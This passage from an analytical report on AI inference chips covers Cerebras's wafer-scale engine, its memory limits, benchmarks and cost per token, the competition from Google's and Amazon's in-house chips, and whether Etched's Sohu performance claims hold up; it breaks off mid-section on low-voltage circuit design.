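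These sales directly threaten Etched. Kurian named financial firms among the customers driving TPU demand, and Etched's first rack went to Jane Street, a trading firm. Google can offer such a customer a chip it already runs in huge numbers, while Etched is only starting volume production.

### The market left for startups

Nvidia's sales to customers other than the largest cloud companies give a rough idea of how much business remains. They came to $47.5 billion in the latest quarter, an annual rate of $190 billion. If Nvidia kept 80 percent of that, $38 billion would be left for its competitors. AMD and all the startups would share the full $38 billion if Google and Amazon stayed out, or $19 billion if Google and Amazon took half.

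Etched's $21 billion valuation and Cerebras's market value of about $28 billion would together require $4.9 billion in yearly sales at ten times revenue, a generous multiple for a hardware company. That is 13 percent of the larger figure and 26 percent of the smaller one. AMD, SambaNova, MatX and Fractile want the same business. Nvidia's revenue is an imperfect stand-in for this market because it includes hardware for training, and the market is also growing fast. Still, the calculation suggests that the startups can survive losing the largest cloud companies as customers but would be hurt much more if those companies became rival suppliers.

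### The startups' reply

Cerebras can point out that OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft have all signed contracts with it despite having their own chip programmes. They would have had little reason to sign if their in-house chips could do everything.

One explanation is that the machines do different jobs. Trainium3 and Google's TPUs use HBM, like GPUs, while Cerebras's wafer uses SRAM for speed. ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* presents Amazon's deal as part of a wider effort by cloud companies to match different chips to different workloads. Amazon planned to use Cerebras's machines for decode alongside its own Trainium chips. Another explanation is shortages, and orders placed because of them could shrink once supply improves.

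A new Amazon product has since weakened the first explanation. On 1 December, the day Cerebras announced its collaboration with Nvidia, Amazon introduced the Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with Amazon's own new SRAM chip. Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that Trainium3 handles prefill and the new chip handles decode, the job Amazon had given to Cerebras. Amazon says its Ergo model produces up to 2,200 tokens per second on the combined system, compared with about 400 on Trainium3 alone. Given how long chips take to develop, Amazon was probably already working on this one when it signed with Cerebras.

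Trainium3SR is only in limited preview, and its speed may be expensive. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Xie and colleagues. Even at half a byte each, these would fill 550 gigabytes of SRAM, as much as 12 or 13 Cerebras wafers hold. Cerebras may therefore keep Amazon's business for some time, especially if its machines cost less per token at the same speed.

Even a large buyer that wants Cerebras's machines can rely on them for only a small share of its computing. OpenAI has committed to 750 megawatts from Cerebras, 2 gigawatts of Trainium, 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia and 10 gigawatts of its own chips. The Cerebras order is very large for that company, but it is only about 5 percent of the four commitments, which run over different periods.

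### What would tell the two readings apart

If large buyers use Cerebras only to fill a gap, their orders should level off as their own chips arrive. Amazon will be the first test, because it plans to add Trainium3SR capacity over the coming months and tune the system for more of the models on Bedrock. If it keeps adding Cerebras machines after that, the wafer must offer something that Amazon's SRAM chip doesn't. OpenAI's next order after it has its own chips in large numbers will be a similar test.

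Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies grew more slowly than its other sales. In-house chips may be part of the reason, but sales to the smaller AI clouds also started from a lower base. Sales to the largest companies still rose by about 70 percent, so these companies have so far used their own chips more to supplement Nvidia's GPUs than to replace them.

The best evidence about Etched will come from customers who could buy either its racks or Google's TPU racks. If a trading firm or a small AI cloud tests both on its own models and chooses Etched, that would show that a startup can beat an in-house chip on cost. If such customers mostly choose TPUs, Etched will have lost the buyers that its investors expected the cloud companies to leave to it.

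## Does Cerebras's wafer-sized chip deliver speed at a price buyers will pay?

In May 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras's service at 981 tokens per second for one user of Kimi K2.6, almost seven times the speed of the next-fastest provider, which used GPUs. This is good evidence of speed but weak evidence of cost, because the published result doesn't show how many users the machines could serve at that rate. Both the speed and the doubt about cost come from Cerebras's decision to make one chip from a whole wafer.

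### Why chipmakers cut up wafers

TSMC prints circuits on round silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. It usually repeats one design many times, then saws the wafer into separate chips. The printing equipment exposes one small rectangle at a time, which limits an ordinary chip to 858 square millimetres, as Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) explain in the SemiAnalysis article *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*.

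Defects are another reason to keep chips small. Cerebras's *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) puts the defect rate of TSMC's 5-nanometre process at about 0.001 per square millimetre. A chip the size of Nvidia's H100 (814 square millimetres) would have 0.8 defects on average, and if defects fall at random, about 44 percent would have none. Cerebras's WSE-3 covers 46,225 square millimetres and would average 46 defects. Only about one wafer in 10²⁰ would have none, so the chip has to work with defects in it.

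The WSE-3 repeats one pattern 84 times in a 12-by-7 grid. On an ordinary wafer, the strips between the patterns stay empty because the saw cuts along them. Cerebras runs wires across these strips to join the 84 areas into one network.

To cope with defects, Cerebras divides the wafer into 970,000 tiny cores and uses only 900,000 of them. Each core takes up about 0.05 square millimetres, roughly one percent of the area of an H100 core, so a defect disables very little silicon. Data travels around the faulty core through spare connections. According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras also pays for custom versions of the upper wiring layers for each batch of wafers, and nearly every wafer is good enough to sell.

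Cerebras calculates that defects destroy 164 times as much silicon on a wafer of chips the size of Nvidia's H100 as on a WSE-3. This comparison overstates Cerebras's advantage because it leaves out the working cores that both companies switch off to make every unit alike. Cerebras disables 7.2 percent of its cores, and Nvidia disables 8.3 percent of the H100's. Small cores make a wafer-sized chip possible, but they give Cerebras hardly any more usable silicon than a GPU maker gets.

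### Memory, power and cooling

About half of the wafer's area is SRAM. Its 44 gigabytes are divided among 900,000 cores, so each core has about 49 kilobytes beside it. A core reads its share at only about 23 gigabytes per second, but all the cores reading at once reach 21,000 terabytes per second. To multiply by a large matrix, the machine splits the matrix across the cores, and each core works on the piece in its own memory and passes partial results to its neighbours.

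The wafer uses about 25 kilowatts. Ordinary circuit boards bring power to a chip from the side, but a board doesn't have enough copper to carry the current across a whole wafer, according to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*, which covers the first generation. Cerebras therefore feeds power straight into the face of the wafer through 84 modules, one for each repeated area. A copper plate with water channels cools the opposite face. Silicon and circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, enough to crack a normal package at this size, so Cerebras put a flexible connector between them.

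This equipment is expensive. Xie and colleagues estimate a total parts cost of about $450,000 for one CS-3 (the system built around a WSE-3) and a separate memory server. The wafer costs only about $20,000 before the custom wiring. The CS-3 also needs water at about 21°C, while Nvidia's 72-GPU racks can use water at up to 45°C, so operators of Cerebras machines have to run chillers for more of the year.

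### The published specifications

Press reports give conflicting figures for the chip, mainly because Cerebras now sells the same wafer in two versions and some reports give totals for a whole rack. The transistor, core and compute figures below come from Cerebras's 2024 announcement and its current chip page, *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026). The memory figures for the older version come from Patel and Singh, and those for the newer version come from Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference*.

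| | WSE-3 (2024) | WSE-3 Turbo (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| System | CS-3 | CS-4 |
| Transistors | 4 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Active cores | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21,000 TB/s | 43,200 TB/s |
| Advertised computing speed | 125 petaflops | 250 petaflops |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. Cerebras's figures are for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Xie and colleagues report that the company assumes seven out of every eight numbers are zero, an assumption that doesn't hold for ordinary language models. Without it, the WSE-3 performs 15.6 petaflops, about as much as seven B200 GPUs at the same 16-bit precision. Cerebras's claim that the Turbo has 56 times the computing power of Nvidia's B300 is therefore a poor guide to the Turbo's performance.

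A B200 can do about 280 operations for each byte it reads from memory, while the WSE-3 can do only 0.74. Decode for a single user needs about one operation per byte when each weight takes two bytes. Serving one user could therefore in theory use all of the wafer's arithmetic capacity, but it leaves nearly all of a GPU's idle. The wafer has much less spare capacity, so it gains less from batching many users together.

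### How many wafers a model needs

A wafer-sized chip with 44 gigabytes of memory can't hold a large model, so an operator has to combine several. At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and needs four wafers, the number that Xie and colleagues report Cerebras using for Llama 70B. A trillion-parameter model needs 23 wafers at one byte per weight and 12 at half a byte.

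The KV cache has to fit as well. The table divides the total memory needed by 44 gigabytes and rounds up. For the smaller model it uses the Llama cache from the first section, about 160 kilobytes per token at one byte per number. For the larger one it assumes a compressed cache like DeepSeek-V3's, about 35 kilobytes per token at the same precision. The cache takes two bytes per number in the first row and one in the others.

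| Model | Weights | Weights only | With 64 requests of 8,000 tokens | With 64 requests of 96,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 140 GB | 4 wafers | 7 | 49 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1 byte each | 70 GB | 2 wafers | 4 | 25 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1,000 GB | 23 wafers | 24 | 28 |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 GB | 12 wafers | 12 | 17 |

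With long texts, the older 70-billion-parameter model needs more wafers than a model 14 times its size at half a byte per weight. Cache compression therefore helps Cerebras a great deal. The counts are minimums because an operator that can't fill every wafer completely will need more.

The last column is closer to how people use coding agents. Xie and colleagues recorded about 432,000 requests from tools such as Claude Code and Codex and found a median prompt of about 96,000 tokens. Nearly half of the requests were longer than 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May. Cerebras had planned for an average of 64,000, but requests to its service would naturally be shorter because it refused the longest ones.

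*Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that an even larger model, the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, would need about 20 systems to accept a text of a million tokens and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. The 40 systems would cost more than $20 million and use a megawatt of power.

GPUs offer much more memory for the money than Cerebras's wafers. According to a comparison by Xie and colleagues in May, a customer could buy five of Nvidia's GB300 racks for the price of 24 Cerebras CS-3 systems. The five racks would have about 100 terabytes of HBM, and the 24 systems about one terabyte of SRAM.

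### Spreading a model over several wafers

The connections out of a WSE-3 carry 150 gigabytes per second, a sixth of what a Blackwell GPU gets from NVLink. Refilling the SRAM from outside would take 0.3 seconds, while the cores can read all of it in two microseconds. The weights therefore have to stay on the wafer during decode.

External memory can ease this limit in training, but not in decode. Patel and Singh note that it lets a CS-3 hold a model of up to 24 trillion parameters, and *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025), an academic review, concludes that separate memory frees the wafer from the usual constraints of GPUs. Training can work this way because the machine applies each weight it fetches to a very large batch. In decode, the machine needs its weights again for every token, and a 150-gigabyte-per-second connection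 is far too slow for that.

Cerebras can't easily add more connections to the outside of the wafer, because all 84 areas have to be identical for the wires to line up. Any circuit added for the edge would also take up space in the middle, where it couldn't reach the outside.

The company therefore gives each wafer a group of consecutive layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. The first wafer runs its layers and sends a small set of results to the second, and so on until the last wafer produces a token. GPU operators often split each layer across several chips, which speeds up a single user's answer. A pipeline doesn't provide that speedup, because the wafers work one after another. Extra wafers let the system hold a larger model or serve more people, but each user's tokens arrive slightly later.

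With only one user, 11 of the 12 wafers in a pipeline would be idle at any moment. To keep them all busy, the operator needs at least 12 groups of requests in the pipeline at once, each with a cache that takes up SRAM. Xie and colleagues point out that this defeats much of the purpose of the wafer, which is to run fast with small batches.

Moving data between wafers is not the main limit on speed, however. At 981 tokens per second, a new token appears about once a millisecond. Suppose Kimi K2.6 fills 12 wafers. Even if every wafer read all its memory for each token, this would take 25 microseconds in total. Twelve transfers between wafers, at the CS-3's delay of 5 microseconds each, would add 60, bringing the total to less than a tenth of the millisecond. Most of the rest probably goes on passing partial results between cores and on software delays. This would explain why a wafer with 2,600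 times the bandwidth of a B200 produces tokens only about seven times as fast.

### Independent measurements

The table lists outside tests of Cerebras and of Nvidia's recent hardware. *Cerebras Runs Trillion-Parameter AI Model 7x Faster Than Any GPU Cloud* (2026) reported Artificial Analysis's Kimi K2.6 result, and The Energy Mag confirms a speed of nearly 1,000 tokens per second.

| Model | Date | Service or hardware | Tokens per second per user | Tester |
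|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | May 2026 | Cerebras | 981 | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K2.6 | May 2026 | next-fastest provider, using GPUs | about 146 | Artificial Analysis |
| GLM-5 | August 2026 | eight Nvidia B200s with specialised software | 494 | Shan and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 31B | August 2026 | Nvidia's Groq-based LPX | 3,400 | Artificial Analysis |

Only the first two rows compare the same model. The 146 is 981 divided by the reported ratio of 6.7. The GPU provider had to share its chips among paying customers and may have used larger batches to cut costs, so the ratio compares two services, not the top speeds of the two kinds of chip. GLM-5 is a smaller model than Kimi K2.6, and its test used short prompts on a private server. Still, its 494 tokens per second suggests that GPUs can get within a factor of two or three of Cerebras's speed if their owner gives up enough throughput.

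Academic measurements of the wafer are older. *WaferLLM* (2025) describes software that runs Llama models on the WSE-2, Cerebras's previous chip, and compares it with Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made on the same generation of process. The wafer was 606 times as fast at multiplying a matrix by a vector, the main operation in decode for one user. It was only 38 times as fast for decode as a whole, because other steps and software limits offset most of the gain.

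The wafer's energy advantage was much smaller, at 1.7 times as many tokens per joule. If it was 38 times as fast, it must have drawn about 22 times as much power. A GPU uses far less energy per token when it serves several users together, so the wafer's lead in efficiency would probably disappear in a busy data centre. The test doesn't cover either company's current hardware or include the cost of the machines.

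### Claims by Cerebras and OpenAI

On 13 August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras's machines at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. The reported speed is useful evidence because OpenAI is a customer that can choose its hardware, though it has also lent Cerebras money and stands to gain if the company does well. OpenAI had started using Cerebras's machines in February with Codex-Spark, which ran at over 1,000 tokens per second. Codex-Spark was OpenAI's first GPT model to run on anything other than Nvidia hardware, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*.

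Cerebras (2026) claims that the CS-4 is up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* traces the figure to GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, at more than 4,400 tokens per second. The claim therefore implies a GPU speed of about 147 tokens per second, but GPUs have run much larger models faster than that in tests.

For the largest models, Xie, Shan and Chu similarly expect nearly 4,000 tokens per second from the CS-4 and 2,000 from the CS-3, against 100 to 200 from Blackwell GPUs. Their estimate for Cerebras looks too high and their estimate for Blackwell too low. OpenAI advertises only 750 tokens per second for its own large model on Cerebras, and SemiAnalysis itself had measured 494 on Blackwell GPUs that month.

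Cerebras also extrapolates from internal tests that the CS-4 can exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models of more than 10 trillion parameters. The links between wafers are fast enough to allow this. At half a byte per weight, a 10-trillion-parameter model needs 114 wafers, and 114 transfers at the CS-4's lowest delay of 2 microseconds take 0.23 milliseconds, about a quarter of the time available for each token. But 114 wafers fill 38 racks and use about 5 megawatts, and users' caches would need additional space. The claimed speed is therefore more believable than the idea that many customers could afford such a system.

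### What customers pay for speed

AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds, so their prices show what they think a faster answer is worth. The table combines figures from Xie, Nanos and Kan's article, OpenAI's announcement of Ultrafast, OpenAI's November price list (*Flagship models*), and Harris's 2026 Nvidia blog post (*How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*).

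| Service | Hardware | Speed relative to standard | Price relative to standard | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 Fast | probably ordinary hardware | 2.5×, later about 1.75× | 6× | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | Cerebras | up to 14× | not published | not published |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | up to 8× | 6× | $300 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast | not stated | not stated | 3×, then 6× from March 2027 | $120, then $240 |
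| GPT-6.2 Sol Ultrafast | not stated | not stated | 3×, then 6× from March 2027 | $30, then $60 |

Only one OpenAI service in the table is known to run on Cerebras, and it has no listed price because OpenAI offered it only to selected customers. The name "Ultrafast" doesn't identify the hardware, since GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast version runs on Nvidia's GPUs. If Astra's standard speed is close to Sol's, eight times that speed would be a little over 400 tokens per second, which is consistent with the independent GLM-5 result.

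There is reasonable evidence that some buyers will pay several times the normal price for speed. SemiAnalysis, whose spending on AI peaked at a rate of $10 million a year, kept paying for Anthropic's fast mode even as its speed fell from 2.5 to about 1.75 times the standard. In OpenAI's announcement of Ultrafast, John Crepezzi, who works on AI assistants at the trading firm Jane Street, praised it for making developers more focused and productive. But OpenAI chose which early customers to quote, and the announcement doesn't show what they paid. Jane Street is also an Etched customer, so it doesn't seem to have settled on one kind of hardware.

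The premium for a given amount of speed has already fallen. In the spring, Anthropic's customers paid six times the normal price for at most 2.5 times the speed. By October, OpenAI's customers paid the same multiple for up to eight times the speed, on GPUs. OpenAI then cut the multiple for GPT-6.2 from six to three until the end of February, perhaps to attract users to a new service or because too few were willing to pay six times as much. In either case, Cerebras can't count on a high premium for speeds that GPUs also reach.

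OpenAI also sells a cheaper fast service. Its *Fast mode for API Customers* promises at least 80 tokens per second on GPT-5.6 Sol 99 percent of the time, and up to 2.5 times the standard speed. On the newer GPT-6 models, Fast mode costs twice the standard price. A moderate increase in speed will be enough for many customers, so Cerebras can win only those who value going from about 100 tokens per second to 750.

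Fast tokens can be cheap when the model is small. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in August 2025 Cerebras offered GPT-OSS-120B at over 3,000 tokens per second for 69 cents per million output tokens. At half a byte per weight, the model's weights would fit on two wafers. Larger models and longer texts need more wafers, which adds to the cost users have to cover.

### How many users cover the cost

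A rough calculation shows how much the cost per token depends on the number of users. At $20 million, the 40-system installation for DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost $7 million a year, or about 22 cents per second, assuming it lasts four years and needs another $2 million a year for power and space. Suppose each user receives 750 tokens per second.

| Price per million output tokens | Users needed around the clock to cover the cost |
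|---|---|
| $30 | 10 |
| $10 | 30 |
| $3 | 99 |

The installation has memory for 256 requests at once, so at premium prices it could make a lot of money. The calculation leaves out revenue from input tokens, which would increase the profit, and the cost of developing the model and the seller's margin, which would reduce it. It also assumes that each user still gets 750 tokens per second when the system is busy, which no public test has confirmed or ruled out.

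The margin for error is much smaller at the low prices common for open models. Cerebras's choice of models fits this. Xie and colleagues found in May that the largest model in full production on its public service had only 120 billion parameters. Cerebras had never offered DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2, two of the most popular large open models of 2025, and had withdrawn Llama 70B and 405B. Xie and colleagues suggest that it may have withdrawn the Llama models because of the cost of serving them. The same machines may make sense for OpenAI, which can charge more for its models.

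### Leaving prefill to Amazon's and AMD's chips

The arrangements with Amazon and AMD use disaggregated inference to reduce the wafer's workload, which could lower the cost of each token. Amazon's Trainium chips or AMD's GPUs handle prefill and send the KV cache over Ethernet to the wafers that hold the matching layers.

In the first section's example, the prompt has 8,000 tokens and the answer has 1,000. Each token needs about the same amount of arithmetic in prefill as in decode, and the wafer, unlike a GPU, has little spare arithmetic capacity. If arithmetic were its only limit, the wafer would spend eight-ninths of its time on the prompt, and moving prefill to other hardware would let it generate up to nine times as many answers.

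By this reasoning, Cerebras's claimed gain of up to five times is plausible. Barchart's *CBRS Stock Alert* (2026) gives the AMD figure as tokens per second per watt, compared with a Cerebras system. That is the right measure if it includes the power AMD's GPUs use. The gain will be smaller for agents that repeatedly send much the same text, because the operator can store the cache and skip most of the prefill.

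The transfer itself should take only about 2 milliseconds for a 96,000-token prompt on a trillion-parameter model. The compressed cache from the earlier table takes up 3.4 gigabytes, and it is divided among 12 CS-3 wafers that all receive their parts at the same time.

Amazon (2026) announced its version on 13 March and expected to launch it within a couple of months, only through Bedrock. By August, Cerebras expected the launch in the first quarter of 2027, most of a year later than planned. AMD (2026) announced in July that Cerebras would install AMD's Helios racks in its own data centres and offer the combined system through its cloud first. Cerebras planned to put that system into production in the last quarter of 2026. The companies have not published customer results to support the claimed fivefold gain.

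These arrangements leave the cache on the wafer during decode, so they don't solve the memory shortage. Cerebras says the CS-4 can also divide the work within each layer, with another company's chips storing the cache and computing attention while the wafer handles the rest. Nvidia does something similar with its Groq-based racks. But the data then has to cross the network twice per layer. In a model with 60 layers, 120 crossings at 3 microseconds each would add 0.36 milliseconds per token, which would limit a user to about 2,800 tokens per second even if the chips' computation took no time.

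The mix of prefill and decode machines can also turn out wrong, as Cerebras's managers acknowledged in June. Xie, Shan and Chu point out that reasoning models increased the need for decode, and agents with reusable prompts later reduced the need for prefill. The machines last five years or more, so a ratio that suits today's traffic may not suit the traffic they handle later.

### The CS-4 and its successor

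Cerebras announced the CS-4 on 18 August 2026 and said shipments would begin that quarter. Both The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* and Xie and colleagues report that the underlying chip is unchanged, although StorageReview describes the CS-4's processors as newly developed. Cerebras doubled the clock speed by supplying almost twice as much power. Each rack holds three wafers and uses 125 to 135 kilowatts.

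Xie and colleagues expect each user to receive tokens nearly twice as fast, for about the same cost of parts per wafer, which would be an improvement for customers who pay by the token. But they expect little gain in performance per watt, because power rises almost as much as speed. Cerebras claims up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3, based on internal tests and projections. That figure probably includes the use of another maker's chips for prefill. Cerebras claims a fivefold gain from that arrangement, which would still leave a twofold gain unexplained.

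Cerebras's first three generations held 18, 40 and 44 gigabytes of SRAM per wafer. The CS-4 still has 44, and the next chip may not have much more, because SRAM cells no longer shrink and a larger memory would have to take space from the cores. Cerebras is exploring a second wafer of ordinary memory bonded to the first, and another wafer that carries data in and out by light. Xie, Nanos and Kan doubt that either will be easy, because heat can distort such large pieces of silicon.

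According to Webull's summary, management plans to launch the CS-5 in the second half of 2027 and to double performance every year. Faster wafers will help with models that already fit in their SRAM, but if models and texts keep growing while the SRAM on each wafer does not, each customer will need more wafers.

### The missing measurement

The most useful test would run the same large model on Cerebras's machines and on Nvidia's, with prompts of about 100,000 tokens, and count how many users each system can serve at 500 tokens per second per user. Dividing the full cost of each system, including any prefill machines, by its total output would give the cost per token at that speed. SemiAnalysis's InferenceX already measures most of this for GPUs but does not include Cerebras. If Cerebras's wafers produced tokens more cheaply, customers would have a reason to keep buying them after GPUs become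 easier to get. If the tokens cost more, Cerebras would have to rely on customers who need speeds that GPUs can't reach, and compete for them with Nvidia's Groq-based machines.

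## Does Etched's chip do what the company says?

Etched has a working chip and has shipped a rack of these chips to a customer, but no independent tester has published measurements of how fast the rack runs a language model. In 2024 the company planned a chip for a single kind of model and promised specific speeds. The machine it sells now runs more kinds of model, and Etched has given far fewer numbers for it.

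### The 2024 plan

In June 2024, Etched announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers. A transformer alternates between attention and large matrix multiplications applied to each token separately. Etched planned to build this sequence of steps into the chip's circuits. It could then leave out most of the control logic that a GPU needs to run any program, and use the space for arithmetic. But Sohu couldn't run protein-folding models such as AlphaFold 2 or the models that choose advertisements on Instagram. Etched wrote that its chips would be "useless" if a new architecture replaced the transformer, and its chief executive, Gavin Uberti, said the company would "die" (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

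Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would process more than 500,000 tokens per second on Llama 70B and replace 160 of Nvidia's H100s, which would make each chip equal to 20 GPUs. The comparison used prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128. Etched received its first chips from TSMC only in 2026, so the Sohu figure must have come from calculation or simulation.

Most of those 500,000 tokens belong to prompts. Each token needs about 140 billion operations, two per parameter, so the claim implies 8,750 trillion operations per second for each chip, a little over four times the H100's peak for 8-bit numbers. If Etched had counted only answer tokens, each chip would have needed about 75 times the H100's peak, which is not believable. The answers therefore account for about 29,000 tokens per second, or 6 percent of the total.

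Etched justified the extra arithmetic by estimating that the H100's matrix-multiplication circuits use 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or 3.3 percent, which seems to leave a lot of room for more. Wafer objects that much of the rest is cache, registers and memory controllers, which any such chip needs, and estimates that specialisation frees only 10 to 15 percent of the silicon. That estimate may be too low, because Wafer counts 17 billion transistors for a 60-megabyte cache that would need about 3 billion at six transistors per bit. The objection still holds, because arithmetic units need other circuits to supply them with data.

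Wafer nevertheless finds the twentyfold claim plausible for large batches and short texts. It multiplies a threefold gain in arithmetic, a threefold gain from keeping the units busy (Etched expected over 90 percent use, compared with about 30 percent on a GPU) and a twofold gain from running attention and the other matrix multiplications at the same time. Wafer bases the twofold gain on Etched's patents, which describe two engines, each with its own HBM, one for the weights and the other for the KV cache. Reads of weights and cache would never compete for bandwidth. But a split fixed in hardware leaves some bandwidth idle whenever a model or batch needs a different balance.

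XPU.pub's *Etched Sohu Commits Transformers to Silicon* also judged the gains feasible, but warned that even a small change in model design could make a fixed chip inefficient. It gave the example of a networking processor whose makers added a fast fixed circuit to extract five values from each packet of data. The circuit lost its value when the customer decided it wanted seven.

### Operations per byte

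Adding arithmetic capacity speeds up a chip only if arithmetic is the bottleneck. Etched argued in a 2024 post that it is, even though decode alone is memory-bound, because an operator can mix prefill and decode in one batch. In Etched's example, each step processes the whole 2,048-token prompt of one new request and one token for each of 127 other requests. A request spends one step on its prompt and 127 on the rest of its answer, so the operator can sustain this mix indefinitely.

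For a 70-billion-parameter model with two bytes per number, each step requires:

- **Operations:** (2,048 + 127) × 70 billion × 2 = 304 trillion
- **Weights to read:** 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB
- **KV cache to read:** 127 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2,175 × 2 × 2 bytes = 72 GB

The factors in the last line are 127 requests, 64 layers, 8 key-value pairs per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value, 2,175 tokens of text, 2 because each pair has a key and a value, and 2 bytes per number. Dividing 304 trillion operations by 212 gigabytes gives about 1,400 operations per byte.

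Nvidia's H200 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 4.8 terabytes per second, or about 206 operations for each byte it reads. It would therefore spend about seven times as long on the arithmetic as on the reading, so Etched was right about this workload.

The calculation uses 64 layers for Llama 3 70B, which has 80. It also counts every request at its final length, although most are still partway through their answers. Correcting both errors raises the cache to 88 gigabytes but leaves the ratio at about 1,300. The length of the answer matters far more, so the table repeats the corrected calculation for longer answers to the same prompt.

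| Tokens in each answer | Operations per step | Weights read | KV cache read | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 304 trillion | 140 GB | 88 GB | about 1,300 |
| 512 | 358 trillion | 140 GB | 386 GB | about 680 |
| 2,048 | 573 trillion | 140 GB | 2,060 GB | about 260 |
| 8,192 | 1,433 trillion | 140 GB | 16,500 GB | about 86 |

Longer answers keep each request in decode for more steps, so more requests are in progress for every new prompt, and each has a cache to read. At 2,048 tokens the ratio is only a little above the H200's balance point, and at 8,192 it is well below. The two largest batches wouldn't fit in an eight-chip server at this precision, and smaller batches would lower the ratio further.

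Long answers slow a chip like Sohu more than they slow a GPU. Wafer estimates Sohu's bandwidth at about 4.8 terabytes per second, the same as the H200's, so it would need about 1,800 operations per byte to reach the claimed speed. Etched based that speed on one-byte numbers, which double the ratios in the table. The ratio is then about 2,700 in the 128-token case, enough for the claimed speed, but only 520 in the 2,048-token case. In that second case, Sohu would run at less than 30 percent of the claimed speed, or about 143,000 tokens per second. Eight H200s at Etched's figure of 30 percent utilisation would process about 34,000. Sohu's advantage over them would fall from about 15 times to about four.

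Reasoning models are the clearest case, because they write thousands of tokens before they answer. For agents, it depends on how much of the input is new. If a coding agent sends 96,000 tokens of new text and gets back 1,000, prefill dominates and Etched's argument becomes stronger. But agents mostly resend text the operator has already cached, which leaves mainly decode over a very long cache. For Llama 70B at one byte per number, each new token requires reading almost 16 gigabytes of cache. Even including the attention arithmetic, that allows only about 25 operations per byte, however large the batch.

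Mixture-of-experts models also weaken the 2024 argument. Such a model might have a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, and use 32 billion of them for each token. Etched's mixed batch of 2,175 tokens would then need 139 trillion operations, less than half as many as for Llama 70B, but the chips would have to read nearly all 500 gigabytes of weights. They would perform at most 280 operations per byte read, before counting any cache. Compressing the cache helps with long texts but doesn't reduce the amount of weight data the chips must read.

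### From transformers to inference in general

Etched changed its public descriptions of its product within a year. In a job advert for a *Head of Customer Fulfillment & Operations*, online by September 2025, the company still wrote that Sohu "only supports transformers". By November, it was advertising an inference system "purpose-built for transformers". In June 2026, Etched no longer used the name Sohu and announced that its systems were running DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mamba.

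DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama are transformers, but Mamba is a state-space model. It updates a fixed-size summary with each token instead of keeping a KV cache that grows with the text. Running Mamba shows that the chip isn't limited to transformers. But this is an easier test than it sounds because, as Wafer points out, Mamba's developers rebuilt its second version around matrix multiplication so that it would run well on GPUs. Etched hasn't said which version the chip runs or how fast.

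Etched probably changed the hardware before it changed its adverts. TSMC takes months to make a chip, and Etched got its first chips back early in 2026, so it must have settled most of the design in 2025.

Uberti has also changed his argument about memory. In 2024, Etched said that memory bandwidth was not the bottleneck for modern models. On 30 June 2026, the hosts of the technology talk show TBPN asked Uberti how much of the transformer bet remained (*America's Tech Wishlist, Comcast Splits in Two, Tristan Thompson in the Ultradome*, 2026). He replied that models need far more arithmetic and far faster memory, and that "for decode it's all about bandwidth".

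When Etched gave up the fixed design, it lost some of the silicon savings it had hoped for, perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the chip if Wafer's estimate is right. It also took on more software work. In 2024 it expected to write software only for transformers and planned to make all of that software open source. In July 2026 it was recruiting engineers to train AI systems to write kernels, and in August it listed "self-improving kernel agents" among the things it still had to build.

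A customer can expect Etched's machine to stay useful for several years even if developers rearrange attention or mix it with other methods. The design is still specialised, because a chip built only for inference can leave out circuits needed only for training, as SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched launches with $800M in funding* (2026) explains. But Etched now attributes most of its advantage to low-voltage circuits and shared memory. Neither depends on the transformer, so Nvidia and other chipmakers could adopt versions of them.

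### Low-voltage inference

Uberti told TBPN that heat prevents a GPU from using more than about 50 percent of its theoretical arithmetic. A chip that gets too hot lowers its own clock speed, which engineers call thermal throttling. Etched's remedy is to run the chip's arithmetic circuits, or "math blocks", at less than half the voltage of most AI chips. The power a circuit uses for switching follows a simple formula:

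**dynamic power = switching activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency**

Each time a circuit switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, which takes energy proportional to the square of the voltage. Halving the voltage at the same clock speed therefore cuts power to a quarter, as Hamid of Kleiner Perkins notes. Transistors also switch more slowly at lower voltage, so the clock usually has to slow down. If the clock speed also halves, each circuit uses an eighth of the original power but does half the work. The table shows how extra circuits make up for the lost work.

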